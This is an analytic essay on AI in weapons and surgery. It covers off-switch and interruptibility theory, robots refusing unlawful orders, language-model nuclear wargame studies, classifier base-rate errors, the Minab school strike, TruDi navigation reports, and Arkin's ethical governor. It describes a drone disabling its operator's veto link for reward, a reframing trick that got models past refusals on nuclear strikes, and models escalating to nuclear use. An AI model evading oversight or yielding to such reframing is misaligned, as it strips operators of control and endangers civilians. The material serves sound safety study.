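In Hamilton's story, destroying a site is worth 10 points whether or not the operator approves, so a veto is only an obstacle. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot for which a veto also provides information. The robot's objective is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain whether a particular action would do so, while the human knows. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

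Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to destroying a site being worth +10 to the operator, and a 20% probability to it being worth −20, perhaps because the site is a friendly radar station.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the operator allows the good strike and stops the bad one.

Waiting is the best choice, so the robot would lose 4 points by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. They contrast this with earlier work by Soares and colleagues (2015), who tried to adjust a robot's objective so that it would accept being switched off. At best, this made the robot indifferent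 between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

The proof depends heavily on the human's judgement. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the strike is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 8 − 12e. If the operator is wrong more than a third of the time, this falls below 4 and the robot does better by ignoring the operator. If the robot is certain that the strike is worth +10, even a small chance of a mistaken veto makes waiting the worse choice.

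Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. A drone operator with a blurred picture and two seconds to decide may be closer to the toddler than to the perfectly rational human in the theorem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to people who reason imperfectly. It concludes that, with such a person, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee this.

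Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to identify useful actions to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, too much uncertainty made the robot less valuable to its user, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also covers only one decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. These results are mathematical, and the work doesn't show that an armed drone would behave the same way.

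### Learning as if nobody had intervened

*Safely interruptible agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016), addresses a problem that arises when people interrupt a robot during training. Suppose a practice drone earns 10 points for a target in the north and 8 for one in the south. On half of the northern flights, an instructor takes over and brings the drone home, so it earns nothing. A learning rule that averages the points earned will value the northern route at 5, so the drone will learn to fly south, where nobody interrupts it.

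An off-policy learning rule avoids this by estimating, at each step, what the best next action would earn, even if the drone did something else. When the instructor turns the drone for home, the estimate for flying on therefore doesn't fall, and the northern route keeps its value of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, with some limits on how often people interrupt, off-policy methods can learn the best behaviour for a given reward as though nobody had interfered.

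If Hamilton's drone learned this way, and its designers treated vetoes as interruptions, its expected score would be 100 points with the tower standing, so it would gain nothing by destroying the tower. But it would learn nothing from the vetoes, so it would head for the three forbidden sites on every mission, and someone would have to stop it every time. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot learns from a veto that the strike was a bad idea.

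The method works only if the training treats vetoes as outside interventions. If it treats them as an ordinary part of the world that makes the drone lose points, as in Hamilton's story, the behaviour that earns the most reward includes cutting the link, and an off-policy rule would learn to cut it.

### When the order itself is wrong

These remedies help when the robot's goal differs from what its operator wants, but not when a commander deliberately orders an attack on a clinic. The commander approves the target, which satisfies the approval constraint. If the robot is uncertain about the commander's wishes, it asks, the commander says yes, and nobody interrupts the attack. Making a drone better at learning what this commander wants would only make it more dangerous to the patients.

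Protecting people who shouldn't be attacked requires a rule that doesn't depend on the commander's wishes, such as a ban on attacking medical facilities, and a weapon that refuses orders that violate the rule. Many armed forces already require human soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

The main argument for giving weapons the same ability is that replacing soldiers with obedient machines removes a check on those in command. An officer who wants a massacre normally needs many people to take part, any of whom might refuse or report it. An officer with a fleet of drones might need nobody else. Hutler and colleagues argue that surgeons can't escape their obligations by delegating to a robot, and their argument applies to commanders too.

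Opponents can reply that the robot usually won't know enough to refuse. An order may contain only map coordinates, and the robot has to work out what is there. The same errors that lead a robot to attack the wrong target could lead it to refuse a lawful order, leaving soldiers without protection. An enemy who knew the robot's rules could paint medical symbols on missile launchers. Commanders might also start treating the robot's compliance as proof that an attack is lawful, and check less carefully themselves.

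A robot that can disobey might be harder to control, depending on which orders it can refuse. If it can refuse to fire but never refuse to stop, its operator keeps the kind of control that matters most in Hamilton's story. Refusing to fire can still lead to deaths, as when an air-defence gun refuses to shoot at an incoming missile. Refusal is therefore easiest to justify for planned attacks, where there is time to send the order to a second officer, who can review the reason for the refusal and take responsibility for any override.

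The hardest objection to answer seems to be that whoever controls a robot's software can remove the rule that makes it refuse criminal orders. Refusal might stop a rogue officer or an enemy who has captured a control station. It would do much less against a government that had decided to commit the crime, because the government could have the rule deleted first. The rule is still worth having for cases like the rogue officer.

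Experiments with language models suggest that rewording a request can overcome a refusal. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When he presented the decision as a move in a board game, all nine models he tested took part. If a weapon's refusals failed this way, a commander could easily misuse it by describing a real attack as an exercise.

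### Language models in simulated wars

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues also tested how readily language models escalate a conflict. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of invented nations. The models could negotiate trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated significantly early on. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers.

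Newer models escalated further in a longer game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached at least the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

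All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation made its already extreme choices worse. None of the models chose any of the eight options involving a concession or surrender, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne attributes the difference to time pressure, but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Even so, testing a system only without time pressure could miss this kind of behaviour.

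Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied details such as which country was deciding. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, choosing from a fixed set of options shown in random order. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, and the combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% to 23%.

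GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis lasting many turns | Tactical strikes or worse in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the final move of a game | A launch in 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a written scenario | Under 2% of answers |

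The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. The instructions probably matter too. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win. Launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. These instructions repeat Hamilton's scoring problem in words, because they make victory the objective and leave out deaths. Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and offered no reward for winning.

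Touchent also found that language could affect whether a model launched. In a scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. In a follow-up test, he kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned the harm to people, which the prompt had left out. But several other models launched almost every time in every language, so switching languages isn't a dependable safeguard.

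Models often answered the same question differently. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

None of these experiments involved a robot. The models read descriptions of a crisis and picked an action, without interpreting a camera image, steering an aircraft or identifying a target. They also played national leaders or their advisers, while a drone's controller makes much narrower choices. Many such controllers contain no language model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using such games to generate hypotheses and probe mechanisms, and cautions that the models are not stand-ins for real leaders or governments. Jensen and colleagues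 had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than officers facing the same scenarios.

The results apply more directly to staff who ask a language model for advice before they give a robot its orders. A recommendation that changes when someone repeats the question is a poor basis for choosing a target, even if the drone works perfectly.

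## When the robot mistakes what it sees

A drone with a sound objective, a lawful order and a rule against attacking noncombatants can still kill a farmer if its software mislabels him as a fighter, because the rule depends only on that label. Surgical systems have the same weakness. A limit that keeps an instrument away from an artery protects the patient only if the system has located both correctly.

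The program that assigns such labels, called a classifier, sorts sensor data into categories. A classifier with high overall accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Why most of the people flagged may be noncombatants

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in an area are combatants. A classifier examines everyone, correctly flags 95% of the combatants, and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

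In a group of 20 combatants and 980 noncombatants, the robot flags 19 of the combatants and 49 (5%) of the noncombatants. Of the 68 people it flags, 72% are noncombatants, whom nobody may attack.

The classifier is as accurate as it was in testing. But noncombatants outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so it flags more noncombatants than combatants even though its error rate is low for both groups. The proportion of flags that are wrong changes greatly with the share of combatants, even if the classifier stays the same.

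| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Noncombatants flagged | Noncombatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 50 | about 48 | about 48 | 50% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |

This calculation is quicker with odds. The classifier flags combatants 19 times as often as noncombatants (95% versus 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a combatant by 19. In the original example, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at 19 to 49. The odds after a flag would be even only if one person in 20 were a combatant.

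A manufacturer that tested this classifier on equal numbers of combatants and noncombatants would find that 95% of its flags were correct, and could truthfully advertise that figure. In the area with 20 combatants, only 28% of its flags would be correct. To predict how often the flags will be correct, a buyer needs both error rates and an estimate of what share of the people in the area will be combatants. Commanders often don't know that share, and it changes as civilians flee or fighters move out.

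Looking again doesn't necessarily help. If a drone circles, re-examines everyone and acts on the first flag, each pass adds to every noncombatant's risk of being wrongly flagged. If errors were independent from one pass to the next, 14 passes would be enough to wrongly flag more than half of the noncombatants at least once.

The example assumes that the classifier has no other information. When a drone is watching one house because of a reliable tip, its flags are much more likely to be correct, so good intelligence can help more than a better camera. But a false tip can make a wrong flag look convincing.

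### Recognising a fighter is harder than recognising a tank

A tank has tracks, a turret and a long gun, and few civilian vehicles look like one. Developers can collect thousands of pictures of tanks, and people will usually agree on what the pictures show. Machines still misidentify objects. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after classifying them as missiles. But better sensors and more training pictures can reduce this kind of error.

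The legal status of a person or building under the rules of war often can't be seen. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals looks like a fighter in civilian clothes. A medic may carry a pistol for self-defence. Someone lying still in a ditch could be wounded, asleep or taking aim, and someone with both arms raised could be surrendering or waving to a friend.

Suppose all 20 combatants in the area carry rifles, and so do 50 farmers. A perfect rifle detector would flag all 70 people, and 50 of them, or 71%, would be noncombatants. That's about as bad as the original classifier. A better camera wouldn't help, because the detector already identifies every rifle correctly.

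A person's status can also change within seconds while their appearance barely changes. A fighter who has just been disabled by a bullet wears the same uniform and may still be holding the same rifle. The crew of a correctly recognised tank might be climbing out to surrender. A weapon that checks its target once and then dives can hit someone who was disabled or began to surrender after the check.

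Training a program to recognise status is difficult for the same reasons. Someone has to label each example, and a picture of a man with a rifle doesn't show whether he was a fighter. If the label comes from an intelligence report, the program learns to repeat the report's mistakes. Pictures of real surrenders are much rarer than pictures of tanks, and a staged surrender may look quite different from a frightened person trying to surrender under fire.

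Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The sensors detect the shots correctly, but the error is about the shooters' intent. Armed forces already use software that does more than recognise vehicles, including Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants.

Humans make these mistakes too. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because US forces misidentified the target. A fair test of a machine therefore compares its errors with those of trained people who have the same pictures and time to decide. A high error rate alone shows that the task is hard, but not that a person would do it better.

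### The school in Minab

A building's status can also change while its outline stays much the same. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A UN fact-finding mission found that the school had operated since 2016, had murals, school signs and playgrounds, and was separated by a wall from the naval base next door. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission concluded that US forces had neither updated their targeting databases nor confirmed that the building was a military objective. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime,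 because the failure "went beyond mere negligence".

In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) summarises the mission's finding as a reckless failure of target verification, but argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission is an investigative body and can't convict anyone. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon still hadn't published its own report in October 2026, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections.

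The role of AI is less certain. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told reporters anonymously that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose and manage targets. The officials said that Maven received the site's old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, though the officials couldn't explain why.

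Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The officials described people who gave a system an outdated record and relied on it to detect the error, not a program visually misidentifying a school as a barracks. The Straits Times also lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, but it cites the same Bloomberg investigation, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

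The evidence about the outdated record is stronger. Commercial satellite images show that builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting, so the correct information existed for years but couldn't affect the decision.

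The speed of the strikes made the old record more dangerous. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven did in minutes much of the list-making that had once taken staff hours. If 1% of the records behind 1,000 targets are out of date, ten strikes will hit the wrong kind of place. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

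A fully autonomous weapon would also have this problem if people gave it the same database. It could navigate perfectly, hit the building on its list and report success.

### Unfamiliar places and deliberate disguise

Classifiers often do worse in conditions that differ from their training examples, even when a person would consider the difference trivial. Engineers call this brittleness. Snow, dust, a different camera angle or an unfamiliar style of building may be enough to make a classifier less accurate.

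A robot trained on varied data can still mistake what it sees. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust it to improve the test results, they fit it more closely to Europe, and its performance may drop in tropical places that were in the training data. They wouldn't see the drop, because they never test there.

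This scenario is hypothetical, as is the same team's example of a forest-trained model that misidentifies desert vehicles, and neither includes a measured error rate. A weapon in service should be judged by its error rates on the people and vehicles it will actually encounter, but outsiders can rarely check these. If moving to a new region raised the false-flag rate in the original example from 5% to 10%, the classifier would flag 98 noncombatants instead of 49, alongside the 19 combatants, and 84% of the people flagged would be noncombatants.

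In war, the enemy also causes errors on purpose. Troops hide tanks under netting and put out inflatable copies for the other side to waste missiles on. Someone who knows how a classifier works may be able to print a pattern that makes it mislabel a vehicle, although a person would still recognise the vehicle at once.

Disguise is most dangerous to civilians when combatants dress like them. Suppose half of the 20 combatants put on farmers' clothes, and the classifier flags those ten only as often as it flags real farmers. It will flag about ten combatants instead of 19, and still flag 49 noncombatants. If the developers respond by lowering the threshold for flagging people in farmers' clothes, it will flag more of the disguised combatants but also many more farmers.

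A test result is likely to go out of date faster for a weapon than for a medical device, because an enemy who learns what fools the classifier will do more of it. Surgeons have to deal with unusual anatomy, scarring and blood on the lens, but nobody is trying to deceive the device.

### Sinus surgery and the TruDi system

Surgeons who operate through the nose work close to the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply it with blood. They can use a navigation system to show where their instruments are inside the patient's head. If the display is wrong, even a skilled surgeon who follows it correctly can put an instrument in the wrong place.

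The TruDi Navigation System is one such product. The surgeon holds the instruments, so it isn't a robot, but the same kind of error could mislead a surgical robot. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates what the company called "the shortest, valid path between two points" that the surgeon has chosen.

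Tuoi Tre News published a Reuters investigation of what happened next, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of a patient injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Nobody has confirmed the reports from either period.

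At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation on 23 June 2022, according to court records cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436*. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Donna Fernihough, who had her operation in May 2023, alleges in her suit that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted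 as an error, because a path a millimetre off is a very different mistake from a path through an artery.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury. It points out that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

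Integra is right that the reports have limits. They often lack detail, and several may describe the same incident. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but Reuters doesn't say how many operations were performed. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity about AI may also have made people more likely to file a report. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations that ended in strokes, so we can't use those two cases to separate the effects of the software from those of anything else his operations had in common.

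Reports about other devices show that the number of reports can differ greatly from the number of real AI errors. Reuters found 1,401 reports to the FDA about devices on the agency's list of AI products, but only 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports alleged that heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one, but the company was judging its own product and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

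Because of these gaps, the reports can't show whether TruDi's software was at fault. The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate whether AI caused the strokes, but it is weak evidence that it did. Better evidence would include the number of operations before and after the change, and a comparison of the old and new software on the same scans. For each injury, investigators would need the instrument's true position and the position shown on the screen. A court order keeps some of the evidence in the two lawsuits confidential, including the surgeon's records in Ralph's case.

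### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to set the threshold for acting according to the harm a mistake would cause. The treatment threshold from medicine, H / (H + B), also works for a weapon if H is the harm of attacking a noncombatant and B is the benefit of attacking a combatant. If planners consider the harm nine times as great as the benefit, the weapon should attack only when the probability that the target is a combatant exceeds 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. In the original example, a flagged person has a 28% chance of being a combatant, so the weapon should attack none of the 68 people flagged.

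For 90% of the people it flags to be combatants, while still catching 19 of the 20, the classifier's false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. Developers can more easily make the classifier stricter, but then it misses more combatants. A strict setting might flag ten of the 20 combatants and only one noncombatant. The classifier would miss the other ten combatants, some of whom might kill people later. Somebody also has to choose the ratio of nine to one, which isn't set by the law of war. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt.

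The threshold for a warning in surgery should be very low. If failing to warn about an artery is 99 times as bad as a needless pause, the system should warn the surgeon once the probability of an artery reaches 1%. However, up to 99 in 100 of these warnings would be false, and surgeons might start ignoring them.

A threshold is useful only if the software's probabilities are accurate, which is hard to achieve. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of combatants and noncombatants, it will overestimate the probability that someone is a combatant wherever combatants are rare, unless someone corrects for their actual share. A classifier can also give a wrong label a high probability when it encounters something unlike anything in its training data. Software that reported its uncertainty accurately would often report high uncertainty, leaving operators with more cases to judge themselves.

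Adding an independent sensor can help much more. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the first but its errors are unrelated, and the weapon treats someone as a target only if both sensors identify them as a combatant. Together they flag about 18 combatants and two or three noncombatants, so the share of noncombatants among those flagged falls from 72% to about 12%. However, the weapon misses one more combatant, and the second sensor adds weight, power use and cost.

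Most of this gain disappears if the sensors make the same mistakes. An ordinary camera and a thermal camera may both detect a farmer's rifle. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's 49 false flags, more than half of the people both sensors flag will still be noncombatants. In Minab, extra cameras on the missiles might not have helped if they had only confirmed that the building matched the one on file. A recent picture reviewed by someone who hadn't seen the old label would have been a more independent check.

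The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that AI may quickly compare target data from several platforms to check whether the information is true, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Some targeting experts hope that software will also check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. But staff could take the absence of a warning as proof that somebody has checked the target, which is close to what the officials say happened before the strike. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

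The simplest remedy is to hold back when unsure, which is often acceptable in surgery. Treatment for chronic sinusitis can usually wait, so a surgeon who doubts the navigation display can recheck it against a visible landmark or stop, though stopping may mean a second operation. Stopping is much more dangerous during heavy bleeding, or when an air-defence weapon faces an incoming missile. An enemy who learns which conditions make a weapon hold fire can also create them deliberately.

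Holding back also requires a reason to doubt, and an old database entry can look as certain as a new one. Armed forces could give target records an expiry date, after which nobody may use them without a fresh check. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or ten analysts working ten hours a day for five days. A commander who wanted to strike sooner would need more analysts or fewer targets.

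## Rules that stop an unlawful attack before the weapon fires

An ethical governor is a module that checks each proposed attack before a weapon fires. The best-known design comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He proposed the project to the US Army in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. His team named the module after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. The module sits between the controller and the weapon, so engineers could in principle add it to an existing robot.

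### How the governor decides

Arkin's team writes P for the set of all the robot's possible responses and ρ for any one of them. The lethal responses are divided into a permitted set, P_l-ethical, and a forbidden set, P_l-unethical. The ρ that reaches the weapon must never belong to P_l-unethical. If the controller proposes a forbidden attack, the governor replaces it with a null response, and the robot continues its mission without firing.

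Nobody could list every unlawful attack in advance, so the governor checks each proposal as it arrives, using two sets of coded rules. C_forbidden contains prohibitions, mostly from the laws of war. One of them blocks an attack if the target has been identified and is near a cultural landmark. C_obligate contains obligations from the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and where a force uses its weapons on a particular mission. An example is "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The rules of engagement change often, but two people must approve any change to a prohibition from the laws of war.

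An attack has to pass five checks:

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need for the attack.
2. The perception software must have identified the target with enough certainty. It gives each object a label, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ, which has to reach a threshold τ that people set before the mission.
3. Every prohibition in C_forbidden must be false. If one is true because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
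4. At least one obligation in C_obligate must be true.
5. The governor must find a way of attacking that keeps the harm to bystanders acceptably low.

The weapon holds fire by default. It may attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and an obligation calls for it, which is stricter than the law of war. Unlike the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story, which could attack whenever no rule prohibited it, this weapon needs explicit permission at every step.

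### Limiting the harm to bystanders

The search in the fifth step starts with the most effective weapon. The program tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards any that would break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings ("carnage" in the pseudocode) and keeps the position with the least. If even that position would do too much harm for a target of this importance, the program switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, the robot doesn't fire.

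The estimates depend on figures for each weapon, which the team made up for the prototype. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, converted from feet:

| Weapon | Chance of success | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.15 m | 0.3 m |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 3 m | 6 m |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 300 m | 600 m |

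The radius for noncombatants is always twice the radius for combatants, which gives civilians a safety margin.

A second made-up table defines "too much harm". A person rates the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no harm to bystanders, level 2 permits low harm, levels 3 and 4 permit medium harm, and level 5 permits high harm.

### The simulated missions

The team tested the governor in a simulator with an unmanned aircraft whose controller attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone, the area where the mission rules allowed attacks. The controller ordered an attack, but the governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked it. The scenario is based on an event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral, as Arkin, Wagner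 and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building. It then found one that spared both, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. It approved the attack because the mission's settings allowed limited harm to bystanders.

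These runs show that the program applies its rules as its designers intended. But the scenarios supplied correct information about the target from the start, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, so the runs don't show how often the program would prevent an unlawful attack in a real war.

### One convoy, labelled correctly and incorrectly

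Suppose a drone finds two trucks on a farm track, 100 metres from a house with ten people inside. The mission rules require engaging enemy convoys in this area, and the commander has rated them at level 2. The threshold τ is 90%.

In the first version, the trucks carry enemy fighters, and the software labels them an enemy convoy with 95% certainty. No hospital or cultural site is nearby, so no prohibition applies, and the convoy rule supplies the obligation. The governor tries the bomb first. The bomb has to land within 300 metres of the trucks to hit them. That puts it within 400 metres of the house, well inside the 600-metre radius for noncombatants. Ten likely casualties are too many at level 2, so the governor rejects every position for the bomb and switches to the missile. Nobody except the fighters is within 6 metres of the trucks, so it approves the missile.

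In the second version, the trucks carry a family moving house, but the software gives them the same label with the same certainty, so every check produces the same result. The ban on attacking civilians doesn't apply, because the software has classified these people as non-civilians. The governor counts the family as the target, so it estimates that no bystanders will be hurt. It approves the missile, and its records show a lawful attack.

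The governor would have blocked the attack if the software had been only 85% certain, or if the family had parked beside a hospital or outside the kill zone. The location rules depend on where the trucks are, not who is in them, so the governor is much better at preventing attacks in the wrong place than attacks on the wrong people. Arkin's team acknowledged this weakness and called accurate identification "a major assumption of this research".

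### The rest of Arkin's design

The governor is one of four components that Arkin (2009) lists in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army. Another, ethical behavioural control, builds the rules into the controller so that it proposes fewer unlawful attacks.

The ethical adaptor works after a strike. If the strike does more damage than the robot forecast, the adaptor makes the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances. Arkin calls this an analogue of guilt. He says in Robohub's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017) that the robot will stop attacking altogether after enough bad outcomes. But the strike on the family wouldn't necessarily trigger the adaptor, because if the software still labelled the dead as combatants, the damage would match the forecast.

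The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues reply that the responsibility advisor can require a particular person to accept responsibility in advance. Before a mission, the operator has to read and acknowledge every obligation, plus any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training, and then type their name. In a feasibility test, an experimenter posing as a new user confirmed that the program displayed the right rules. The test didn't measure whether reading them made anyone's decisions more lawful. The advisor identifies someone to hold responsible, but that doesn't settle Sparrow's point about fairness, because an operator who signed for the convoy mission had no way to foresee that the software would mistake a family for fighters.

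The advisor also manages overrides. One operator can stop an attack immediately, but overriding the governor's decision not to fire requires two people, and the system reports that override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

The proposed override reverses whatever the governor has decided, which is dangerous if that decision changes. Suppose an operator overrides an approved attack to stop it, and the governor then withdraws its own approval because an ambulance has arrived. If the override is still on, it now permits the attack, unless the two-person requirement prevents this. A stop command that always takes priority would be safer.

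The Army project also surveyed roboticists, policymakers, soldiers and the public. Arkin reports that 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, but 56% disagreed with letting such a robot take human life at all. The typical participant was a man in his twenties or thirties who already had a positive attitude to robots, so neither figure is a good guide to wider opinion.

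### A governor for a patient and a caregiver

Arkin later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so a patient who is grateful or upset may look indifferent. Caregivers misread the patient's expression, which harms their relationship.

A robot sits with a patient and caregiver and watches for signs of trouble, such as shouting or one of them starting to leave the room. When a rule applies, the robot speaks or gestures to calm the situation. The rules come from occupational therapy guides rather than the laws of war. The robot also estimates the patient's shame and embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy, so it can step in gently before an argument starts.

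Unlike the military version, this governor restrains people instead of the robot that carries it. Both versions have the same weak point, though, because they depend on the robot recognising what is happening. Arkin told Robohub that the hard part was detecting when someone's dignity was at risk. In early 2017 his team was testing the system on people aged 50 or older but had not yet tried it with Parkinson's patients.

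### Proportionality and unforeseen cases

Critics doubt that a program can judge proportionality. Nallur (2020) concludes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that no known governor could make the inference this requires.

In Arkin's governor, a person rates the military necessity of a target, a table sets the acceptable harm to bystanders, and the program only estimates casualties and looks up the answer. This leaves the legal judgement to a person, who makes it before the mission, when they know least about the circumstances. The judgement is also very crude, because rating a target at level 5 removes the limit on bystander harm, while moving it from level 3 to level 4 changes nothing. The table is useful as a cap on what the robot may do, but an attack can stay within it and still be disproportionate.

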